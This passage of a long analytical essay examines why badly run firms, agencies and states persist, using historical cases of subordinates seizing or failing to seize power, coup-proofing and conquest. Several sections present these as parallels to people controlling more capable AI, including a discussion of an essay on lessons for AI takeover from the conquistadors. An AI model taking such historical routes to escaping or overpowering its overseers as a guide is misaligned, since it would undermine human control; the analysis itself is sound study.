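|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and Hofmann | Listed firms, 14 advanced economies | About 4% in the mid-1980s, up to 15% in 2017 |
| Altman and colleagues | Listed firms, 20 largest economies | About 7% in 2020 |
| Park | Listed firms, South Korea | 27.6% in 2025, up 15.8 points since 2017 |
| Economist Writing Every Day | Assets of Chinese non-financial firms | 10% in 2016, 16% in 2024 |

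The South Korean figure may overstate the problem. The share is nearly twice as high on Kosdaq, which lists smaller and younger companies, as on the main exchange, and some Kosdaq firms may be losing money because they are new. Zombies also tend to be small. In Banerjee and Hofmann's data, they held only 6% to 7% of listed companies' assets. Over time, about a quarter disappeared and 60% recovered, though these often relapsed.

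In China, firms compete fiercely but very few close. The country has more than 100 makers of electric vehicles, and a record 26% of its listed firms expected to report a loss for 2025, according to Semafor's *A quarter of Chinese firms expected to report net losses for 2025* (2026). Some of those losses reflect weak demand and a property slump. But private debt also grew rapidly between 2008 and 2016, and Dallas Fed's *China debt overhang leads to rising share of ‘zombie’ firms* (2025) notes that domestic savings financed all of it, so there were few foreign creditors to force closures. When unprofitable firms keep producing, prices fall and well-run firms lose money too, which makes losses a less reliable sign of incompetence.

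### How often organisations end

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years, which works out to about 13% a year. Listed American companies last longer. About half disappear from the stock market within roughly ten years, or about 7% a year, mostly because another company buys them. That is a little higher than the 5.4% a year at which ordinary autocracies end, but about six times the rate for revolutionary regimes.

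A company takeover is comparable to the end of a regime because a new group takes charge, but it is poor evidence of incompetence because buyers often want good companies. *Does Employee Ownership Enhance Firm Survival?* reports that companies whose employees owned at least 5% of the shares were only 76% as likely as others to disappear between 1988 and 2001. That fits the idea that people who depend on an organisation keep it going, but employee owners may also have worked harder.

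A market will contain many badly run companies at any one time even if bad management makes them much more likely to close. Suppose 100 companies open every year and half are badly run. If badly run companies close at 10% a year and well-run ones at 5%, the market settles at 500 badly run companies (50/0.10) and 1,000 well-run ones (50/0.05). A third of all companies are then badly run, although bad management doubles the risk of closing. If badly run companies close at 20% a year instead, their share falls to a fifth.

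Laws can speed up this process. *Zombies, Insolvency Reform, and Misallocation of Capital* (Nilsson Hakkala and Kumar, 2026) found that productivity rose 3.5% in the five years after bankruptcy law reforms. Zombie firms had to pay more to borrow, and firms that had been short of credit could invest more. So competition does correct incompetence, but slowly, and only if better-run firms can grow and nobody covers the losses of badly run ones.

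Public agencies escape most of the market pressure that badly run companies face. *Not With A Bang, But A Whimper* contrasts an idealised private firm, which will go out of business in a ruthlessly competitive market if it makes bad decisions, with an idealised government body that has a monopoly and needs no profit. Real organisations fall somewhere between the two. A driver who dislikes the licensing office can't use a competitor, and his taxes fund the office anyway. A safety regulator can neglect inspections for years before a fire or leak exposes the problem. Voters can dismiss a government, but each has only one vote to judge hundreds of agencies.

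Agencies do close, however. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973, an annual closure rate of only 0.3%. His sample left out agencies that had already closed by 1923. David Lewis followed agencies from their creation and found that 62% of those set up since 1946 had closed by 1997. They were more likely to close when their political opponents came to power, so closure is not a reliable sign that an agency did its work badly.

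## When the less able control the more able

Many badly run agencies employ experts who know far more about the work than the officials above them. Kings and dictators have often had subordinates more able than they were, too. These cases are the closest historical parallel to people directing AI systems more capable than themselves. Soviet geneticists and American atomic scientists never won control from superiors who understood their work less well, but Frankish palace officials, Egyptian slave soldiers and Japanese warlords all took power from the rulers they served.

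### Lysenko and the geneticists

In the 1920s the Soviet Union had some of the world's best geneticists. Nikolai Vavilov, the best known of them, collected seeds in about fifty countries to breed better crops. By the end of 1948 the government had suppressed their science in favour of the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed and rejected statistics.

*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) attributes the rise of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko largely to his promises. Stalin's seizure of peasant land had caused hunger, and officials wanted quick results. Geneticists offered new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko claimed he could produce them in two or three. He also recommended chilling seeds before sowing. Experts advised testing this thoroughly, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to start at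 once. By 1935 the method had proved laborious, and it sometimes did harm because fewer seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure.

Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the national academy of agricultural sciences on false charges, and Lysenko became its president. In 1939 he and an ally complained to the prime minister that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

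Biologists went on criticising Lysenko after the war, so he asked Stalin for help. He had promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest. Stalin backed him and personally reviewed his speech for the academy's August 1948 session. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end of the session, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his speech. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and the others did so later, except for Joseph Rapoport, whom the party expelled. Officials then dismissed or demoted several thousand people.

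Lysenko never had much power of his own. Stalin let a journal criticise him in 1952, and he lost the government's support when the party removed his next patron, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1964. Stalin and Khrushchev controlled the geneticists through Lysenko, who told the two leaders what they wanted to hear.

Their control was also less complete than it looked. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetics to breed a productive, disease-resistant wheat, but he told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's approach. A ruler who doesn't understand the work can't easily tell which methods people are using, even if he can punish open disagreement.

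Physicists fared better than biologists. Party ideologists planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that only the military value of nuclear research stopped it. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology. He lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. The physicists probably had more influence because a failed bomb would have been hard to explain away, while Lysenko could blame poor harvests on the weather for years.

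### The atomic scientists

On 17 July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at a Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the atomic bomb they had helped to create unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused to surrender. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) acknowledged that the Army already had the bombs and that the decision was Truman's. An earlier version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, had asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures, and Szilard rewrote it to widen its support.

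Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Kenneth Nichols, an Army officer, who passed it to Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves didn't send it to the secretary of war until August. The secretary's assistant filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman ever saw it. Szilard's knowledge of physics didn't help him, because the petition had to go through Groves, who wanted to stop it.

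The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In June a panel that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had advised the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The petition also came late. The first test had succeeded on 16 July, so the government needed physicists much less than it had a year earlier. We can't know from this case what would have happened if most of them had stopped work in 1944.

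Oppenheimer lost his own influence nine years later. He had opposed a rapid effort to build the hydrogen bomb and had past ties to communists. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and voted four to one in June 1954 not to restore it. Most of the scientists who testified supported him, but Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, did not. Oppenheimer knew as much about weapons as he had before the vote, but officials could no longer show him secret papers or ask for his advice on them, and other physicists carried on the work.

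Both cases show that people can control experts who know far more about a subject than they do. They are weaker evidence that fools can control clever people, because Groves was a very capable organiser and Stalin was formidable at politics.

### Servants who took over

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century until 751. The office of mayor of the palace began as manager of the king's household, but its holder gradually became the real head of government. Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, describes the last Merovingian kings as long-bearded men who owned a single country estate, travelled by ox-cart, and gave ambassadors whatever answers the mayor suggested.

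Einhard had reason to exaggerate, since he was a friend of Charlemagne, whose father, the mayor Pippin, had taken the throne. In *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, the historian Rosamond McKitterick points out that Einhard wrote seventy years after Pippin did so, and that the earlier annals are no more reliable. The historian Ian Wood believes that there were strong Merovingian kings until quite late and that the dynasty's authority became insignificant only from 719. Fouracre, in *Comparing the resources of the Merovingian and Carolingian states*, observes that even in Einhard's version the kingdom still had its wealth and power, which the mayors held.

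The mayors found it harder to take the kings' title than their wealth. In 656 a mayor named Grimoald sent the late king's son to an Irish monastery and put his own son on the throne, but the family could not hold it. His relative Charles Martel, Pippin's father, governed without any king from 737 until his death in 741, but did not take the title himself. Two years later his sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. Wood thinks they still needed one to make their power legitimate and to limit opposition from the nobles.

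In 749 Pippin sent envoys to ask the pope about kings who had the title but no authority. The *Annals of Lorsch*, in the Medieval Sourcebook, reports the pope's reply that it was better to call the man with the power king. Pippin became king in 751 and Childeric went to a monastery. If Wood's date is right, the mayors had held effective power for about 32 years by then.

Egypt's Mamluks took over much faster. They were enslaved boys, mostly Turks from the steppe, whom the sultans bought and trained as cavalry. In November 1249 the sultan al-Salih Ayyub died while Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. The Mamluks helped defeat the French, who surrendered in April 1250 along with their king. The new sultan, Turanshah, had begun to give the best posts to his own followers, and in early May the Mamluks murdered him. They put his father's widow on the throne, followed by one of their own commanders,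 though for a few years they kept a child of the old dynasty as joint sultan. Mamluks governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

In Japan the warrior Minamoto Yoritomo won a civil war, and in 1192 the imperial court named him shogun, or military commander. He governed from Kamakura, far from the emperor in Kyoto. A retired emperor, Go-Toba, tried to overthrow the warriors' government in 1221 but lost within about a month and died in exile. By then the shoguns had themselves become figureheads for their deputies, the Hōjō regents. With some interruptions, military governments ruled until 1868 and left the emperors on the throne. A shogun who claimed the throne would have gained little and given his rivals a good excuse to unite against him.

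### What the subordinates who won had in common

Four conditions might explain why some of these subordinates took control and others didn't.

| Subordinates | Held arms? | Acted as a body? | Controlled pay and supplies? | Had somewhere else to go? | Who ended up deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet geneticists | No | No, most gave way in 1948 | No | Hardly, since few could emigrate | Party leaders |
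| Atomic scientists | No | No, they disagreed | No | Yes, universities | The government |
| Mayors of the palace | Yes | Yes, after defeating rival mayors | Yes | Yes, their own estates | The mayors |
| Mamluks | Yes | Yes | No, until they took over | No | The Mamluks |
| Shoguns | Yes | Yes, after a civil war | Yes | Yes, a base at Kamakura | The shoguns, then their deputies |

In all five cases, the outcome matches whether the more able group was armed, and also whether it acted together. Control of pay and supplies does not predict the Mamluks' success. Having somewhere else to go does not predict the outcome in two cases, because the atomic scientists could leave but lost, and the Mamluks won with nowhere else to go.

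The size of the gap in ability is a worse guide to who kept control than any of these conditions. The gap was probably widest in genetics and physics, where the superiors could barely follow the work but stayed in charge. Young or secluded monarchs lost control to mayors and shoguns who had more experience of war and government, although anyone at court could have understood what the mayors and shoguns were doing.

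Even with arms, the more able cannot resist a less able ruler unless they act together. Stalin's marshals commanded a huge army, and most of them knew more about modern war than he did, yet he killed three of the five in the purges of the late 1930s. The police arrested officers a few at a time, and anyone who thought of resisting had no safe way to find out who would join him.

Ability could still matter indirectly. Sultans armed the Mamluks because they fought well, and a warrior had to win a war to become the first shogun. Ability in fighting and organising may therefore have produced the two conditions that best predict the outcome. With only five cases, a condition could also match the outcomes by chance. There are ten ways to pick three cases out of five, so a condition present in three at random has a 10% chance of matching the three takeovers exactly. With four such conditions, the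 chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have to arm somebody, but an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him. This problem is called the guardianship dilemma. Coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy he was hired to fight, which the usual account leaves out.

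In the model, a force of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x/(x + y). Suppose the general's army has strength 4 and the ruler's guards have strength 1, so a coup has an 80% chance of success. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth 0.4, and attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1. He gets nothing if either the guards or the foreign enemy defeats him.

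| | Enemy of strength 1 | Enemy of strength 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the army beats the enemy | 80% | 20% |
| General's expected payoff if loyal | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| General's expected payoff from a coup | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54 | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.06 |

He rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong, because a country that is about to fall isn't worth stealing. In general he stays loyal if the enemy's strength is at least

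T = (x/c) × [x/(x + 1) − (b + c)],

where x is the strength of the army, b the value of his present position and c the cost of a coup. Here that comes to (4/0.1) × (0.8 − 0.5), or 12.

In this model, a ruler who knows that the enemy is weak can keep the general loyal by cutting the army's strength from 4 to about 1.35. This lowers the army's chance of beating the enemy from 80% to 57%. No coup happens as long as the ruler knows how serious the threat is, but the country may be poorly defended.

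Coups happen in the model because the army understands the enemy better than the ruler does. If he believes the enemy has a strength of 16 when it has 1, he may give the general a full-strength army and lose his throne. If he makes the opposite mistake, he sends an army of 1.35, which wins only 8% of the time. A subordinate who knows more than the ruler is therefore dangerous even when the ruler controls every soldier's pay.

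The Mamluks fit this account quite well, since they killed Turanshah within about a month of capturing Louis. McMahon and Slantchev also cite research showing that coups are less common during wars, but that could be because soldiers at the front are far from the palace. Their model depends on how much the ruler and the army disagree about the threat, which they admit is hard to measure. It also covers only one enemy. They suggest that a ruler who expects to need his army's loyalty for years might prefer to keep a foreign quarrel going.

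An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because these armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. Egypt's generals, for example, let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and kept their own positions. Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* finds that rulers who came to power through rebellion have less to fear because they already share power with commanders they fought beside.

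### Coup-proofing and its cost

Coup-proofing means making a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed. A ruler can weaken his army's ability to act together by splitting it into rival forces, making commanders communicate with each other only through his headquarters, stationing troops far from home, and promoting relatives or members of his own ethnic group.

Coups seem less likely to succeed against rulers who balance the army with presidential guards, militarised police and other separate forces, according to *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, a Duck of Minerva interview with the political scientist Erica De Bruin. But a favoured guard can also give the regular army a grievance, as Kwame Nkrumah's guard regiment did in Ghana.

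This kind of control does the most harm in war, because measures that stop soldiers from coordinating a coup also make it harder for them to coordinate an attack. When Saddam Hussein's Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, many of his loyalist commanders proved incompetent, and the slow advance gave Iran's disorganised forces time to recover. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that Iraq's army fought badly while Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and kept decisions to himself, and fought better once he relaxed these controls in the units he needed most. In April 1988, Iraqi troops took less than two days to retake the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years. Iraq also used poison gas there and had far more troops, so better command was only part of the reason.

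Saddam kept most of his high command after the war with Iran. If he relaxed his controls only because he feared Iran, he should have got rid of his best generals once the war ended. McMahon and Slantchev expected him to keep them because, in their view, able commanders are no worse for a ruler than bad ones. They tried to trace the 27 men besides Saddam who served in Iraq's high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, 11 held the same position, 8 had been promoted, 2 had retired and 2 had died, one in combat and one in an accident. They could not trace the other 4. Even if Saddam purged all 4, he kept 19 of the 25 survivors, or 76%.

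This is useful evidence against the idea that Saddam purged every able general, but it doesn't settle the argument. It doesn't compare the turnover with how many commanders a secure government would have replaced in those years. The accidental death is presumably that of Adnan Khairallah, the popular defence minister, who died in a 1989 helicopter crash that many Iraqis blamed on Saddam. A ruler can also keep a good general but stop him from freely training troops or giving orders, and a list of job titles wouldn't show that.

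### A sample that could give a rate

Historians remember the Mamluks for their victory and Vavilov for his terrible defeat. They have less reason to write about the thousands of able officials who obeyed a duller minister all their lives, or who quietly got their own way. Similarly, the count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader, leaves out the armies that could have seized power but never tried.

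Child monarchs would make a better sample. When a six-year-old inherits a throne, every adult at court is more able than the ruler, usually because of when the previous king happened to die. Researchers could list every such succession in Europe and Asia over several centuries. Using only documents written before anyone knew the outcome, they would record whether each regent commanded troops, had united support, controlled the treasury and owned lands to retreat to. They would then check whether the monarch governed on coming of age, reigned as a figurehead or lost the throne.

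If regents with troops kept power for good in 20% of cases and regents without troops in 5%, researchers would need about 75 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the gap in ability would close as the child grew up, so regents would have only a few years to use their advantage.

To study experts without arms, researchers could collect every formal objection that government scientists made to a policy in their own field, including those that never reached a minister. They would record how many scientists signed, whether the government could replace them and how soon a mistake would become obvious. If the difference between Soviet physicists and geneticists is typical, researchers should find that governments give way more often to experts they can't replace and whose failures they can't hide.

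## When stronger rivals remove dysfunctional states

If badly run states last only where no able competitor is near, a dysfunctional state with strong neighbours should disappear fairly quickly. Foreign rivals are a good test of this idea because rulers have much less control over them than over their own subordinates, as Mobutu found.

### Poland-Lithuania

Poland and Lithuania united in 1569 to form one of the largest states in Europe. Its nobles elected the king and sent deputies to a parliament that had to agree unanimously to act. Under a rule called the liberum veto, a single deputy's objection could end a session and cancel every law it had passed. Władysław Siciński was the first to use the veto, in 1652, when he refused to let a session run past its usual six weeks.

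Nobles valued the veto as protection against tyrannical kings, but it made parliament very easy to obstruct. An ambassador or a rich magnate needed to bribe only one deputy. If each of 200 deputies had a 1% chance of selling his veto, the chance that none would sell it would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Under Augustus III (1733–1763), only one parliament passed any laws.

Because it could not pass laws, the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth could not raise new taxes, and it had little money for an army. A settlement that Russia brokered in 1717 allowed it 24,000 soldiers, but it seldom paid for that many. Prussia had far fewer people, about 2.2 million in 1740, but kept around 80,000 soldiers.

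Yet the Commonwealth survived for 120 years after Siciński's veto before its neighbours began to divide it. Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of its land in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three shared out the rest in 1795.

For much of that time, the neighbours kept the Commonwealth badly governed. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the veto and the elected monarchy, and in 1768 Russia pressed the parliament to make the veto permanent. A paralysed Poland suited Catherine II of Russia, because she could control it without sharing it. She accepted the first partition partly because her victories over the Ottomans had alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia, Prussia and Austria all take Polish land to avoid a war over Ottoman land.

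Poland fell while its government was improving. In May 1791 its parliament adopted a constitution that abolished the veto and made the throne hereditary, and Russia invaded the following year. Long misgovernment had left the country too weak to resist, which helps explain why it lost. But it doesn't explain the timing, since Catherine had tolerated a helpless Poland for decades and invaded after it began to reform.

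### The Qing and the Ottomans

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842, and the Qing dynasty ruled for another seventy years. During the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which probably killed more than 20 million people, British and French troops fought their own war against the Qing and captured Beijing. They then helped the dynasty against the rebels, defending Shanghai and supplying officers for a Chinese force. The Qing had just agreed by treaty to open ports and make payments, and a rebel government might not have honoured those terms.

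Much the same thing happened in 1900, when the court backed the anti-foreign Boxer movement and eight powers sent an army to Beijing. The powers left the dynasty in place and demanded 450 million taels of silver, payable until 1940. As creditors, they now had a reason to keep the government going, just as Japan's banks later did with their failing borrowers. The dynasty's own soldiers brought it down. Troops mutinied in October 1911, provinces broke away, and Yuan Shikai, who commanded the country's best army, negotiated the emperor's abdication and became president.

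Tsar Nicholas I called the Ottoman Empire a sick man in 1853, but it lasted until 1922. In 1833 he had sent troops to protect the sultan from the governor of Egypt. When he fought the Ottomans in the Crimean War, Britain and France joined the Ottoman side. In 1878 another Russian army came close to Constantinople, but Britain sent warships and the European powers made Russia give up some of its gains.

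| State | Early sign of serious weakness | End | Years between | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland-Lithuania | First veto, 1652 | 1795 | 143 | Russia, Prussia and Austria |
| Qing China | Defeat by Britain, 1842 | 1912 | 70 | Its own soldiers and provinces |
| Ottoman Empire | "Sick man", 1853 | 1922 | 69 | Turkish nationalists, after defeat in a world war |

The starting dates are conventional, and none of these states was incompetent throughout. A Polish king led the army that saved Vienna in 1683, and Ottoman troops beat the British and French at Gallipoli in 1915 and 1916. Stronger rivals also took large amounts of land without taking all of it. Russia gained a huge area of north-eastern Asia from the Qing, and the Ottomans lost nearly all their land in Europe.

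### Why rivals spare some weak states

A simple game shows why two rivals might divide a weak state that lies between them even if both would be better off leaving it alone. Suppose an independent buffer is worth 3 to each. A rival that seizes it alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, because the other now has a rival on its border. If both seize territory, each gets 2. Whatever one rival does, the other gains a point by seizing, so they partition the buffer and each gets 2 instead of 3.

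Now suppose a third power will punish any seizure, reducing the payoff of each state that takes part by 2. Seizing the buffer alone then yields 2, less than the 3 from leaving it intact, and joining a partition yields 0. Britain played this role for the Ottoman Empire, but no state did so for Poland.

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) tested the argument about buffers with data on when states died, allowing for their power and alliances. It found that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die than others. The Ottomans' long survival is therefore not typical. According to *State Death* (Fazal 2007), the kind of protection the Ottomans had is rare and depends on something limiting the neighbours' resources or incentive to attack.

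The 2004 study also found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. This is evidence against the expectation that strong states eliminate weak ones, but it tells us less about competence, because large countries are not always better governed than small ones.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru seem to show small, capable groups defeating states of millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described them in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, but he returned the next year and captured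 it.

By then, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up at most 1.2% of his army. The war looks much more like a revolt by the Aztecs' subjects and enemies, which Cortés helped to organise and then took over. But those peoples had not managed to overthrow the Aztecs without him, and they ended up under Spanish rule. The Spaniards must therefore have contributed something important.

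In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won through a combination of technology and cunning. Their technology was good but not overwhelming. He notes that their guns were very slow to reload and that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that experience made the difference, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Francisco Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

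Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited him to a peaceful meeting, ambushed him and ruled through him for several months before killing him. Spain needed another forty years to put down the last serious resistance.

Critics of the essay argued that disease mostly explained the Spanish victories. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir, which started the civil war. In Mexico, smallpox broke up the Aztec chain of command before the final siege. Kokotajlo answered that an empire with 90% fewer people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too. The critics replied that a society that loses nine people in ten may stop functioning altogether, leaving it with far less than a tenth of its former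 strength.

Both sides of this exchange probably overestimate how many people died early on. Mexico's population did fall by something like 90%, but over about a century, and most of the deaths came after Tenochtitlan fell. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories. Perhaps he should have kept it for Peru. Pizarro had sailed down the same coast twice in the 1520s and turned back both times. He was hardly much cleverer in 1532, but he now had royal backing and faced a divided empire.

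Comparing several campaigns helps to separate the possible causes.

| Campaign | Europeans | Epidemic? | Civil war? | One ruler to capture? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | 500, later 1,000 | Yes | No, but many local enemies | Yes | Conquest |
| Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conquest over 40 years |
| Indian Ocean ports, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | No | No | Varied | Portugal took key ports |
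| Southern Chile, from 1550 | A few hundred at first | Yes | No | No | Spain failed |

Kokotajlo answers the argument from disease with the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who succeeded without an epidemic and against enemies who sometimes had more cannons. But Albuquerque wanted only strategic ports, which he could supply and defend from the sea without having to take over the empires behind them.

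Spain never conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture. The Mapuche learned to use horses, killed one Spanish governor in 1553 and another in 1598, and then destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Strong central government made Mexico and Peru easier to take, because people who had obeyed the emperor kept obeying him while he was a prisoner. Their obedience fits the view that power comes from position at least as well as the view that it comes from ability.

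Skill clearly helped Cortés find and keep his allies, but without them he would have had few troops. Disease weakened the defence in both empires, and civil war gave Pizarro a chance he had lacked earlier. These causes depended so heavily on one another that nobody can assign percentages to them. The conquests are also weak evidence about dysfunction, because the Incas maintained excellent roads and storehouses and were not obviously misgoverned.

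Kokotajlo tried to show that an AI might take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquests of Mexico and Peru support the general point that a small force can grow by winning allies one at a time. In his talk, he was less sure how often such attempts fail, and guessed that six to twelve expeditions in the Americas found little and starved.

### Wars that the weaker side wins

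Conquerors can also lose to much weaker opponents. Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), counted 200 wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 2003, and the weaker side won 28.5% of them. Its share rose from 11.8% in 1800–1849 to 20.5%, 34.9% and 51.2% in the next three half-centuries. The last figure is 22 of 43 wars, so chance could move it by about 15 points either way, which is too little to explain the whole rise.

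The gap between the two sides is smaller than it sounds. Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by its number of soldiers and treats a war as unequal if the stronger side's product is at least ten times the weaker side's. He then halves the stronger side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A country with about 3.2 times (√10) its opponent's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers would just qualify.

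The political scientist Andrew Mack had earlier argued that the weaker side can win because it is fighting for its survival, while the stronger side can withdraw without risking its own. Arreguín-Toft objects in his 2001 article of the same name that this has always been true, so it can't explain why the weaker side wins more often than it used to. He argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. If both use regular armies, the larger army should win quickly. If the weaker side turns to guerrilla warfare, it can avoid battle until the stronger side's public or elite loses patience. After 1945, the great powers built mechanised armies to fight each other in Europe, while many rebels copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods, so the combination that favours the weaker side became more common.

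The stronger side can still beat guerrillas by attacking the civilians who support them. Britain won the South African War of 1899 to 1902 after putting Boer families in concentration camps, where up to 28,000 women and children died.

These wars count against the idea that resources decide everything, but they don't show that incompetent governments can beat competent ones. A weaker side needs considerable skill to choose the right strategy and hold its people together for ten years, and coup-proofed armies would find that hard to do.

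Which side won in Afghanistan depends on the end date used. The summary of Arreguín-Toft's book treats it as a war the United States won within a few months. The Taliban lost power in late 2001, but then fought a guerrilla war for most of the next two decades and took Kabul on 15 August 2021. Recording the war as a win for the weaker side reverses the conclusion drawn from Afghanistan, though it raises the weaker side's overall share of wins only from 28.5% to 29%.

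The Afghan government that the Taliban overthrew was also dysfunctional, but it lasted while American forces protected it. Its commanders collected pay for soldiers who didn't exist, and for years it could not hold much of the countryside. The United States eventually lost interest, and as its forces completed their withdrawal, the Taliban, though weak themselves, captured most of the provincial capitals in about ten days.

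### Why conquest became rare

Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, according to a review quoted by the publisher of Fazal's book. But violent state death, by conquest or occupation, almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. In 1991, for example, an American-led coalition restored Kuwait after Iraq had annexed it.

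Such a norm should matter most in Africa. In 1982 the political scientists Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg asked why the continent's weak states persisted. They distinguished empirical statehood, which requires a government to control its people and territory, from juridical statehood, which requires recognition by other states. Chad's government had little control over much of the country around 1980, but Chad kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. African governments had agreed in 1964 to respect the borders they inherited from colonial rule, partly because most had borders a neighbour might dispute.

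International recognition protects a state from annexation much better than it protects a ruler from removal. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, and Rwanda and Uganda helped remove Mobutu from Zaire in 1997, but none of the victors annexed the defeated country. A foreign rival can still replace a bad regime, but it usually has to leave someone local in charge.

*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter from a book by the political scientist Lemke, challenges this account. Lemke studied the developing world and included "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory without international recognition. After 1945, the contenders became less likely to die, but recognised states did not. A norm that protects recognised states should have had the opposite effect. The earlier finding disappears without data from the developed world, so the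 decline in state death may owe a lot to peace among rich countries.

Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. In a note on the book, Gleditsch points out that Lemke counts a territorial contender replacing a government as a state death, which a norm against foreign conquest would not prevent. Lack of recognition can still be fatal. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took about a day to defeat the Armenian government of Nagorno-Karabakh, which no country had recognised, and nearly all of the region's Armenians fled.

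Several writers think the norm against conquest is now failing. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it a crumbling pillar of the post-war order and warns that other powers will be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially with international recognition. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Might Unmakes Right* (2025) points to President Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims. Moses's *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion* finds an older weakness in the norm, which conflicts with the norm that states should stop atrocities because stopping them can require an invasion.

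Researchers at the Oslo institute PRIO expect Russia will probably not win recognition for its conquests, because such recognition has been rare since 1945. Dan Altman's data suggest that the norm against conquest was never as strong as people believed. He counts 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) reports that large conquests have become less common but small, targeted seizures have continued. Weak states may therefore now risk losing a province or an island rather than all their territory.

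If states began dying violently as often as they once did, we would soon notice. If each of about 195 recognised states had a 0.5% chance of violent death every year, roughly one would disappear annually, and the chance of four years without a loss would be only 2%. But if the rate rose only to one such death every twenty years, we might need decades to detect the change. The warnings are reasonable, but for now they rest mainly on one very large invasion and on threats, and we can't tell from these how far the risk to other states has risen.

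### Exposure and ability

Dysfunction lasts where no able competitor is both willing and free to take over. In Poland, it lasted even with an able competitor nearby.

Competence still helps a state survive, but how much it helps depends on how often rivals attack. The table below is based on four invented figures. A badly run state loses 80% of the wars that threaten its existence, and a well-run one loses 40%. An exposed state faces such a war in 10% of years, and a sheltered one in 0.5%.

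| | Annual risk of destruction | Chance of surviving 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, badly run | 8% | 8% |
| Exposed, well run | 4% | 29% |
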